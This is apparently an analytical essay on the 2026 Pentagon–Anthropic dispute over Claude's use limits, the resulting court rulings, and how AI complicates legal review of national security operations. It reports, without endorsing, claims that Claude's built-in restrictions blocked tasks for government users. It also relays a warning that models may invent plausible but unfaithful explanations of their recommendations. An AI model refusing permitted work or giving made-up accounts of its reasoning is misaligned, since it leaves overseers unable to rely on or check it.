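Most of the dated facts here come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Claude Gov's terms were looser than Anthropic's commercial terms, and by January 2026 they allowed even offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited the two disputed uses, but the Pentagon still gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

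In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address".

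On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the clause. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

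Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In his statement, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but said the two disputed uses had never been part of Anthropic's Pentagon contracts. He also accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

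### A review after the announcement

The formal assessment came after the announcement, much as OLC's opinion on the boat strikes came after the first strike. The procurement law that Hegseth cited lets a defense secretary exclude a supplier only after consulting procurement officials and finding in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, dated 2 March, by Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and the government later conceded that it had made procedural errors.

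Just Security argued that the neutral assessment and interagency review that the supply-chain statutes require never took place. Pentagon lawyers did, however, take some part in the negotiations. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael told Amodei by email that he had reviewed the latest draft "with our attorneys" and thought the two sides were "very close".

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and claimed that the company wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably object to that arrangement, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

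Michael also complained in the memo that Anthropic had used the negotiations for its own publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin treated this complaint as the memo's main reason for the designation. Michael's last complaint was that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation, a reference to an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

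### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that one designation rested on the defence procurement law and the other on a separate supply-chain statute. Lin, in California, heard the challenges to the first designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On 26 March she blocked all three measures while the case continued.

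The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the second designation and refused on 8 April to suspend it. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June and that Anthropic filed a second petition.

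On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the procurement law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim about backdoor access and said instead that it could not trust the company. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

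The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

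The two courts gave different weight to Claude's refusals. Lin discussed a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, but it involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to resolve it. Katsas reasonably argued that a company can shape a model's behaviour before delivering it, and testing may not reveal every effect. But that is true of any company's model, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" systems.

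Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them, but do not let the government extend the ban to every federal agency or to contractors' unrelated business. Either ruling could still change. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposed companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

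The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Morse expected this because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Clearinghouse's summary, updated that month, listed the case as ongoing and mentioned no settlement.

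### Buying Americans' location data

Neither court had to decide whether the uses Anthropic refused would be lawful. Suppose a military intelligence agency buys a year of phone location records for an American city from a data broker, which collects them from apps. The records don't include names. An analyst asks an AI model to find every phone that was at a particular protest, trace each one to a home address and match the addresses to names. This might take a team of people months, but a model could do much of it in hours.

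In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The police in that case had demanded the records, not bought them. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think the decision required a warrant for commercially available data. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate did not.

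The purchase is lawful on the agency's reading. The search still needs a proper intelligence purpose, and the attorney general's procedures limit what the agency may keep and share about Americans. Agency lawyers should reject a search meant only to identify protesters. They might approve a nearly identical search to find a foreign spy's contacts in the crowd, and the model would still trace thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

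A contract for "all lawful uses" would add no limit beyond the law. Anthropic's terms would have required the lawyers to ask whether the search amounted to mass surveillance of Americans, even if it was legal. They could have refused it on that ground without deciding how far *Carpenter* extends. Tracking 5,000 phones would presumably count as mass surveillance, but tracking three might not. The government's lawyers would be the first to judge the cases in between.

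Anthropic would probably not notice a breach. Lin found that the company's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read them. The model might refuse a prohibited request, but the company would not learn of it. Detecting a breach would depend mostly on people inside the government, such as an agency lawyer, an inspector general or an analyst willing to complain. They might have little evidence, since the 2024 guidance on Americans' data let agencies choose not to keep records of such prompts.

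The contractual ban would therefore have worked mainly through internal legal review. It would have given a cautious government lawyer a clear reason to say no, and Anthropic could have stopped supplying new models if it learned of a breach. This would have offered some protection, but far less than the veto Hegseth described.

The limit on autonomous warfare had a similar effect. American law does not generally ban weapons that choose their own targets, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can revise or waive. If the Pentagon loosened the directive, an "all lawful uses" clause would automatically allow more uses of a supplier's model, while Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same.

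### What other companies accepted

Hegseth's January order made "any lawful use" the standard term for every AI supplier. At the February meeting, he told the company that many of the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published.

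Neither man was a neutral witness, since Hegseth was trying to get Anthropic to give in and Amodei was writing about a rival. A safety layer, usually software that screens requests and answers, could in principle stop a search that a contract only forbids. But if it blocked lawful requests, the Pentagon could make the same complaint it made about Claude. If it blocked only unlawful ones, someone would still have to decide what the law allowed. Some OpenAI and Google employees evidently shared Anthropic's concerns about the designation, because they filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting the company.

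### NSPM-11's rules for vendors

The White House issued NSPM-11 in June 2026, while both cases were pending. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that agency personnel depend on. They must also ensure that no company materially modifies such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Section 4(a) directs agencies to buy advanced models from several vendors more quickly, which would make it easier to replace a vendor that refuses a use.

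A supplier that could switch off a system during a battle would be a serious danger, whatever its motives, but Lin found that Anthropic had no such power over the models it had delivered. NSPM-11 does not expressly require contracts to permit all lawful uses, so a company might comply with it if it agrees on a limit in advance and cannot interfere afterwards.

Officials could also read "prevent use" to include a contractual right to forbid a use. The Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to the essays by Nguyen and Horowitz similarly describes the memorandum as a penalty for companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. This reading matters because a company can lose its contracts under section 3(b), even those where it is only a subcontractor, if the agencies themselves decide that it has repeatedly acted against section 2.

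The possible exceptions include urgent operational needs, testing and sharing threat intelligence, and agencies may well want them. According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, weeks after Hegseth designated the company a risk.

### Suppliers, elected officials and Congress

The government's case is that voters can hold a president responsible for a war but cannot remove a company's chief executive. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the competing risks. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier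 that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology on which operations depend. In practice, a commander using five companies' models could also face five different sets of limits.

Former national security officials answered that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. In a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, they argued that the Constitution bars the government from punishing a supplier for its beliefs about dangerous uses of its product. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its lawyer made the same point to the appeals court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). CCIA, an industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors.

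The government is right that companies should not direct military operations, and Amodei said the same. But a company that refuses in advance to sell its product for one purpose leaves the military free to pursue that purpose by other means. If companies can lose their other defence business for refusing, few will refuse. The government's argument is also weaker for surveillance than for weapons. Limits on surveillance exist partly to protect citizens from the executive, so the executive should not be the only judge of what they mean.

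Congress is also elected, and it could set these rules by law. Lawfare argued that the rules for military AI should not depend on the ethics of whoever runs a company or the politics of whoever runs the Pentagon. Nguyen suggested writing NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance into law, but government lawyers would still decide what "unlawful" means. To settle the location-data case, Congress would have to say whether an agency may buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and what it may then use a model to find in them. Such a law would apply whichever company supplied the model.

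## What the cases show about secrecy, accountability and deference

The reviews differed most in who took part and in how the lawyers' reasoning reached the public.

| Case | Who reviewed | Could a lawyer block it or take it higher? | How long the reasoning stayed secret | Who outside learned of it | What followed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, 2011 | OLC, for the CIA and the military | OLC could have refused | Almost four years | Some legislators, then the public after a lawsuit | Courts dismissed the families' suits |
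| Drone strikes under the 2013 guidance | Agency's general counsel, NSC legal adviser, Justice Department | Yes, an unlawful nomination went no further | Over three years for the rules | Congress after strikes, the public after lawsuits | Report to the NSC staff within 48 hours of each strike |
| Kabul strike, 2021 | Military lawyers at most | Unknown | Pentagon admitted the mistake after 19 days | Reporters, who investigated it themselves | Inspector general's review, no punishment |
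| Military cyber operations | Mainly Pentagon lawyers since 2018 | Before 2018, disputes could go to the Justice Department; current rule secret | Directive 20 leaked within a year; Memorandum 13 still secret | Defence committees, by statute | No public case |
| Stellar Wind, 2001–07 | One OLC lawyer until 2003 | Yes, the Justice Department refused to certify it in 2004 | Four years until press reports | Two judges and some legislators | Bush changed the programme; courts later supervised it |
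| Libya, 2011 | White House, State, Pentagon and OLC lawyers | They could take it to the president | A few weeks | Congress at a hearing, the press through leaks | No court ruled |
| Boat strikes since 2025 | OLC and a restricted group of eight | No known objection within the group | Opinion still secret in November 2026 | Legislators | Strikes continue; suits pending |
| Autonomous weapons | Service lawyers and three senior officials | Lawyers have no vote on senior approval | No review published | Defence committees, by statute | No public case |
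| AI under the 2024 Framework | Chief AI officers | No required legal review of each use | Rules published at once | The public | No public case |
| Anthropic designations, 2026 | An under secretary who had negotiated with the company | No known objection | Under six months | Two courts, after the company sued | One designation ruled unlawful, the other upheld |

### How the reasoning became public

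Most of what the public knows came from people the White House did not control, such as leakers, reporters, judges and legislators. Just Security's *From Secret Law (2001-2024) to None at All (2025-present)*, an article by an ACLU lawyer, reports that in the Awlaki case the government argued that releasing OLC's opinion could do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. The government lost the lawsuit because it had been forced to admit that a leaked summary was genuine. Officials also weaken their claim to secrecy when they cite an opinion to defend an operation, as the Pentagon did over the boat strikes.

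The Maduro opinion does not fit this pattern, since the administration published it within ten days of the raid. But Just Security pointed out that the administration was still withholding the boat-strike opinion at the time. A government that chooses which opinions to publish can leave out its weakest ones. Publication can also backfire. In 2011 the Obama administration quickly released OLC's first opinion on Libya, which appeared to assume that American forces were entering "hostilities". Hathaway notes that this became embarrassing when Obama later decided that they were not.

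Forced disclosure may also change what lawyers write down. Hathaway thinks the court-ordered release of the Awlaki opinion probably made agencies warier of asking for formal opinions, though she accepts that nobody can prove it. The unsigned papers from the lawyers' group had the advantage of being harder to obtain under the Freedom of Information Act. But officials who fear prosecution will still want a formal opinion, so this effect should be weakest for the operations that carry the most legal risk.

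### Several agencies, one answer

Review generally worked better when lawyers from several agencies could read the file. The errors in the Stellar Wind opinions went uncorrected for almost two years while hardly anyone could read the opinions, and Philbin found the errors within months of getting access. The boat strikes are a counterexample, since eight lawyers from different agencies reportedly approved them unanimously.

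Hathaway saw how this can happen even in a group that nobody has packed. In the later Obama years, the lawyers knew they had to reach a decision by consensus. A lawyer with doubts might raise them tentatively and drop them quickly, or say nothing. The short papers also let agencies agree on a conclusion for different reasons, so nobody had to check whether any one of those reasons was sound.

Her best evidence comes from Britain. For months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the attorney general, Lord Peter Goldsmith, advised that it would be unlawful without a new United Nations resolution. In February he visited Washington, where, he later testified, American officials were "speaking with absolutely one voice". The day after his return he told a colleague that there was a "reasonable case" for going ahead without the resolution, meaning one he could argue in court with a reasonable prospect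 of success but might lose. Talking to more lawyers had made him more permissive, apparently by changing the standard he applied.

American lawyers disagree about that standard too. The lawyers' group never adopted OLC's rule of giving its best understanding of the law, and Hathaway says its members could end up asking only whether an argument was "legally available". Bauer was Obama's White House counsel during the Libya dispute and, according to Goldsmith (2018) in *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering*, warned him of a "looming" legal problem around 10 May 2011, ten days before the sixty-day limit. Bauer (2018) defends giving lawyers more latitude, arguing that they do not really work to a "best view" standard in a crisis and that it wrongly narrows the options they can offer a president. Mary DeRosa, the former NSC legal adviser, replied that the best view matters as an ideal even if lawyers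 sometimes fall short of it.

Bauer may well be right about how lawyers behave under pressure, but an arguable reading of the law is less dangerous when the other side can challenge it in court. Two British Foreign Office lawyers who had opposed the Iraq advice told the official inquiry that the absence of a court should make government lawyers more careful, not less. Their reasoning applies equally to a secret American operation.

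### Which opinions last

Opinions that expand a president's power tend to stay in use after the lawyers who wrote them leave. Jack Goldsmith, quoted by Just Security, explains that later lawyers "pick up on language in the precedents" and extend it to new facts. President Obama's OLC withdrew the interrogation opinions but kept others that took a broad view of the president's power to use force. Hathaway compares the result to the birds of the Galapagos, which evolved in isolation. Each secret decision goes slightly further than the last, until few outsiders would recognise the government's view of the law.

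Goldsmith's withdrawal of the main interrogation opinion in 2004 is only a partial exception, because OLC replaced it later that year with a milder one that still treated waterboarding as lawful. A clearer exception followed a 2017 OLC opinion that the administration could ignore requests for information from the minority party in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, forced the White House to abandon that position (Rapallo 2026). The opinion had harmed senators, who could retaliate, whereas people targeted by drone strikes abroad have no comparable way to get an opinion withdrawn.

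Restrictive opinions may be easier to discard. In early 2025 the White House rejected birthright citizenship and claimed a power to withhold money Congress had appropriated. Both positions contradicted earlier OLC opinions, according to Goldsmith's essay *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* in Executive Functions. Precedent restrains OLC in ordinary cases, but the restraint is weakest when a president badly wants a different answer.

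### Judges and penalties

Courts seldom decided whether the lawyers were right. During Trump's first term, the government detained an American accused of belonging to Islamic State, on the theory that the 2001 authorisation of force covered the group. According to Just Security, the government released him after an appeals court ruled that it would have to prove this to a judge, so no court ruled on the theory. Sometimes a court ruling on one subject helped the executive in another. For example, OLC used the *Hamdi* decision on detention to support killing Awlaki.

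Anthropic's cases reached the merits, as did a dispute over presidential papers. On 1 April 2026 OLC released an opinion that the Presidential Records Act, which governs the preservation of White House documents, was unconstitutional. Some former officials called the opinion "outrageous" and "absurd", according to Lawfare. In May Judge Bates ordered the White House to comply with the Act, but the order did not directly bind the president or vice president (The Standing, *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional*, 2026). Unlike most targets of secret operations, the plaintiffs in these cases knew what the government had decided and could show how it affected them.

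Lawyers rarely face consequences for a bad opinion. The Justice Department's ethics office spent five years investigating the interrogation opinions and found that Jay Bybee and John Yoo had committed professional misconduct. In January 2010 David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled that finding and criticised them only for "poor judgment". By then Bybee was a federal appeals judge, whom the Senate had confirmed in March 2003, fifteen months before the opinions became public.

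Trevor Morrison, a law professor who served in both the Clinton and Obama administrations, called Yoo "a virtual pariah in the academy". Bruce Ackerman of Yale replied in *Lost Inside the Beltway* (2011) that Yoo had published 37 opinion articles in three large newspapers since 2006. Losing some colleagues' respect is a weak penalty if a lawyer keeps an audience and can still get a government job.

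The president's pardon power could weaken accountability further. Dartmouth's *Former White House Lawyers Warn About Executive Abuses* (2026) reports that Goldsmith predicted Trump would pardon hundreds or even thousands of people at the end of his term. Officials who expect a pardon have less need for OLC's approval as protection from prosecution, so lawyers who withhold it would have less leverage than they had in the dispute over Stellar Wind.

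### Can a president's lawyers restrain a president?

After interviewing nearly two dozen current and former national security lawyers, Hathaway concluded that Obama's lawyers took the law seriously but worked in a system that depended too much on their good intentions. The rule of law requires that people not judge their own case, but the president's own lawyers judge whether the president's actions are legal. She still considers the Obama-era process far better than those before and after it.

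Ackerman traces the weakness to how presidents staff and use their legal offices. Until Jimmy Carter's presidency, only the head of OLC and one deputy were political appointees. Now political appointees generally hold all the leading posts, most junior lawyers leave within two or three years, and only two or three senior career lawyers remain to preserve the office's traditions. Agencies in a dispute send OLC written arguments, but the White House can telephone. Elena Kagan, when she worked in President Clinton's counsel's office, used long calls to try to change the mind of OLC's head. Ackerman asks what would stop a future official like David Addington, the vice president's counsel who defended Stellar Wind, from bullying OLC in the same way. He also fears that a White House counsel could replace OLC as the president's public voice on legal questions.

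In *Libya, "Hostilities," the Office of Legal Counsel*, Morrison (2011) argues that presidents have a selfish reason to respect the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Its approval helps persuade Congress and the public only if they believe the office sometimes refuses. A president who ignores OLC or gets an opinion elsewhere will face awkward questions, and doing so often would make OLC's approval worthless. Morrison therefore thinks OLC's traditions matter more than any new institution. He doubts that Ackerman's proposed tribunal of nine judges would help, because the president could reject its rulings too.

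Two other law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, thought Obama had done nothing wrong over Libya. They described OLC as "Keeper of the Presidential Fig Leaf", whose job is to supply a justification for the president's important policies. Morrison replied that this description cannot explain why the Justice Department refused to certify Stellar Wind.

The Libya case supports parts of both Morrison's and Ackerman's arguments. OLC's acting head disagreed with the White House, as Morrison says the office can, but the criticism that followed Obama's decision did not stop the air war. Morrison's theory also depends on the public learning of the decision and caring how the president reached it. Legal review offers little protection when an operation stays secret, or when a president gains more support from defying lawyers than from obeying them.

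Goldsmith has grown more pessimistic about legal limits on the president's use of force. In his 2012 book *Power and Constraint*, quoted by Renan (2020), he argued that the decade after the September 2001 attacks had "established strong legal and constitutional constraints on the presidency". He credited lawsuits, the press and Congress as well as government lawyers. The result, in a phrase quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2012), was "a harmonious system of mutual frustration". In November 2025 he wrote that OLC's precedents on military force provide "no meaningful legal check on the president", in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Killing Helpless Men Is Murder* (2025).

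Goldsmith still thinks OLC has often blocked presidents on other subjects. In February 2025 he complained that the White House had sidelined the office. Trump had made his former personal lawyers attorney general and White House counsel, and the administration's budget director had said he did not want Trump wasting time on arguments about legality. Goldsmith argued that earlier presidents had accepted that their lawyers would stop or change some of their policies.

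OLC's absence was temporary, and within about a year it had approved the boat strikes and the Maduro raid and rejected the records law. The administration evidently still values OLC's approval, as Morrison would expect. But the administration has kept the protection of an OLC opinion while removing many of the people who might have objected, which is closer to what Ackerman feared.

The ACLU lawyer in Just Security sees the boat strikes as a continuation of the past 25 years, because earlier presidents insisted on secrecy and kept judges from reviewing their actions. The lawyer is right about the legal arguments, several of which Trump's lawyers inherited, but understates the change in who reviews a proposal. In 2011 Harold Koh had to argue against two senior lawyers whom Obama kept in government. In *Concentration of Power in the Executive*, Koh (2025) now blames growing unilateralism on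 personalities, institutions and increasingly extreme legal theories, though his own reading of "hostilities" has become one of the precedents that make unilateral action easier.

### Missing refusals and missing mistakes

All of these scholars work from an unrepresentative record. Refusals seldom become public, so the known cases make internal review look more permissive than it is. But classified operations can also contain legal errors that outsiders haven't noticed, which makes review look better than it is. There is no reason to assume that the two biases cancel out.

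Morrison found that about 13 per cent of OLC's published opinions over roughly a generation gave the White House a more or less clear "no". Ackerman thought the true share was probably below ten per cent, because OLC is likely to be more deferential in its unpublished opinions, many of which concern national security. Morrison replied that a count of written opinions leaves out the occasions when OLC talks the White House out of a plan. Ackerman doubted that the White House would accept an informal refusal on anything it badly wanted. Neither had access to the unpublished opinions that could settle the matter.

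Officials' memories may also understate how much the lawyers prevented. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said the lawyers' group had never stopped the government from doing something officials thought was in the country's best interests. Another Obama adviser, Ben Rhodes, could name only one case in which it had. Brennan had wanted to take Ali Musa Daqduq, a Hezbollah commander in American custody, out of Iraq for trial. The lawyers said this required Iraq's consent. Iraq did not give it and later released him. As Hathaway points out, lawyers may have removed other options before Brennan heard of them.

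A register of every proposal sent for legal review would help correct for the missing refusals. It would have to record what the agency first asked for, what the lawyers changed and whether the agency withdrew the plan. An auditor with clearance could publish the totals without describing the operations. Congress already requires the Pentagon to produce a similar list of autonomous weapons that failed review. Lawyers may exaggerate their own influence, so interviews with the officials who wanted the operations would be a useful check.

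Even a complete register would be hard to interpret, because a low number of refusals could mean either that lawyers deferred to planners or that planners knew the law and proposed only lawful operations. To tell these apart, experienced lawyers from outside the agency could review a sample of the files without knowing what the original lawyers decided.

Finding hidden errors requires investigators to review a random sample of approved operations. They would compare the facts given to the lawyers with what the agency later learned, then check whether each operation stayed within its approval. The inspectors general did much of this for Stellar Wind, but only after the programme had become a scandal, and reviews prompted by scandals cannot show how common such errors are.

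### What outside checks add

Inspectors general can provide a second review of the whole file. They can question people in several agencies and compare a legal opinion with what operators did, which the lawyer who wrote it may never have been able to do. But they usually review events after the fact, and the White House can exclude or dismiss them. According to Executive Functions, the White House counsel's office advised in early 2025 that Trump could fire inspectors general on his own authority.

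Allies can object earlier if an operation needs their bases, intelligence or troops. Deeks argued in Just Security that they may also see some of the tools the United States is developing, which gives them leverage. Hathaway is more sceptical, because allies have rarely refused to cooperate and the United States has become more willing to act alone. Allies' lawyers can also press each other to approve an operation, as Lord Goldsmith's visit to Washington shows.

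Because companies can refuse to take part or ask for legal assurance, government lawyers have some leverage, as they did over Stellar Wind through the attorney general's signature. Companies are less able to catch misuse later, since a supplier such as Anthropic may be unable to see how the government uses its model.

Congress has powers over money and nominations that no government lawyer has, but it is short of legal expertise. Hathaway found that the national security committees had at best a handful of lawyers with the necessary clearances and paid more attention to policy than to legal reasoning.

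Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and plan more investigations, but the executive branch has been preparing to resist. Law & Crime reported that in August 2026 OLC extended executive privilege, the president's claim to keep some communications confidential, to Trump's "informal network of public and private advisers". Executive Functions criticised the opinion for leaving out contrary precedents. A later presidential order requires federal contractors to coordinate with the White House before answering Congress's questions about their government work. According to the law firm Sidley, contractors must withhold anything the White House or their agency considers privileged, and could lose their contracts for not complying.

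## What frontier AI changes for the reviewing lawyer

When Patrick Philbin doubted the legal opinions on Stellar Wind, he could visit the NSA and ask people there how the programme worked. A lawyer who doubts an AI system's output may find that nobody at the agency or the company that built the system can fully explain it. Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box". The outer box is the secrecy around national security work, and the inner one is the AI system, because even its designers struggle to trace how it gets from data to an answer.

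Officials can see into the outer box of government secrecy to different degrees. In a Lawfare podcast in July 2025, Deeks gave the example of a Justice Department lawyer who has clearance for a case about nuclear secrets but not for a counterterrorism operation. More clearances would give that lawyer access to the operation, but no clearance would explain how the AI system in the inner box reaches its outputs.

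### From lawyers to engineers

Deeks argues that AI moves power from lawyers to engineers. In the book excerpt published by the Miller Center, she writes that engineers build values into a system, knowingly or not, when they decide which outcomes it should prioritise. Suppose a team is writing software to find rocket launchers in drone footage. If the team makes the software more sensitive, it will miss fewer launchers but wrongly flag more farm trucks. The sensitivity setting affects how many civilians a later strike endangers, yet a programmer may choose it as a technical matter before any lawyer has heard of the project.

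On the podcast, Deeks described an experiment by Lisa Shay of the US Military Academy at West Point and several colleagues. They asked 52 programmers to write software to enforce a speed limit, using real driving data. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding counted and whether the weather mattered.

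A speed limit is about as precise as a law can be, and the rule against attacks that cause excessive civilian harm is far vaguer, so programmers would have even more to decide. But the groups of programmers had different instructions, which probably explains some of the variation in their results. Lawyers could write such instructions if agencies involved them early enough. Deeks doubts that agencies usually do, partly because they buy many of their tools from private companies. She fears that lawyers will end up on "cleanup duty", dealing with problems in systems already in use.

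Many officials also lack the knowledge to challenge an engineer. According to the Miller Center excerpt, the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, interviewed officials at several levels who freely admitted they didn't understand basic AI concepts.

Deeks also expects power to shift from the State, Justice and Treasury Departments, which have been slower to adopt high-risk AI, to the Defense Department and the CIA. She calls this a hypothesis and says she has no direct evidence for it. If she is right, the departments that supply outside lawyers for an interagency review will know the least about the systems.

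### Recommendations without a full explanation

Suppose a model reads intercepted calls, satellite images and informants' reports, then recommends a strike on a warehouse it identifies as a weapons store. If a human analyst had made the recommendation, a lawyer could ask which report mattered most and what would change the analyst's mind. The lawyer can ask the model the same questions, but Deeks warns that it may make up answers that sound sensible but have little to do with what produced the recommendation. The lawyer may also be unable to find out whether a contractor trained the model on data that the government should have had a warrant to collect.

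Alan Rozenshtein, the Lawfare editor who interviewed Deeks, replied that people also give false reasons for their decisions, sometimes without realising it. Deeks accepted this, but said Congress can keep questioning a cabinet secretary and compare the answers, which might be harder with a machine.

How much this matters depends on what the lawyer needs to know. To decide whether the warehouse is a lawful target, the lawyer mainly needs to see the evidence. If the model links each statement to an image or report, the lawyer can check the statement against that source without understanding the model. The problem is worse when the model's judgement is itself the evidence, for instance when it rates a man as a probable militant based on his pattern of phone calls. No single record would confirm or refute that rating.

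Some mistakes have nothing to do with a model's opacity. Early in the Iran war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately, according to a preliminary military assessment described in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). But officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error and not new technology. Even a model that explained itself perfectly would have cited the military's outdated map, and somebody would still have needed to check that map against a recent photograph.

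Lawyers have also misunderstood much simpler systems. Deeks recalls that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once incorrectly described the NSA's tools to the surveillance court because it had misunderstood how they worked. She expects such errors to become common with AI.

### One system with many uses and changing parts

Legal review works best when a lawyer knows what a tool is for. The military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, has no single purpose. The system, built by Palantir, combines intelligence on one map and helps officers choose targets and weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that language models can help users interpret an enemy's intentions, propose courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. Another feature uses a language model to search the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

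The same model could be used to apply disclosure rules and to assess an enemy's intentions. A mistake in the first use may give an ally a document it shouldn't have, while a mistake in the second may get people killed. A lawyer who approved "Maven" as a whole would have decided very little about either use. The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons avoids this problem by approving a weapon for a stated mission, but it doesn't cover planning software.

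Users can also add functions after a review. Palantir offers a tool for building them without writing code, so an officer could create a use for the model that the lawyer did not consider. The agency would not have to buy anything, and the new use might never prompt a fresh review.

The model inside the system can also change. Claude powered Maven's language tools during the Iran war, but other companies' models will have to replace it because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, though it was unclear when CSIS wrote which of them Maven would use. Palantir says its software can work with many different models, so the interface, name and contract could all stay the same after the switch.

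Replacing one company's model with another's would make much of the evidence behind the lawyer's original approval out of date. The lawyer can learn little from tests of Claude about how often another company's model misreads an intercepted call. Engineers who upgrade a missile's guidance system can usually list the parts they changed, but a new language model may behave differently on every task, including tasks that nobody thought to test. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever a supplier updates its own model.

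### No single operation to approve

Reviews of drone strikes and covert actions start with a specific proposal. Deeks has suggested that Congress model rules for high-risk AI on those for covert action, with presidential approval and notice to Congress. Patel (2025), who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* that such rules "presume a discrete set of identifiable actions". Patel pointed out that AI systems supporting battlefield command may run continuously in the background.

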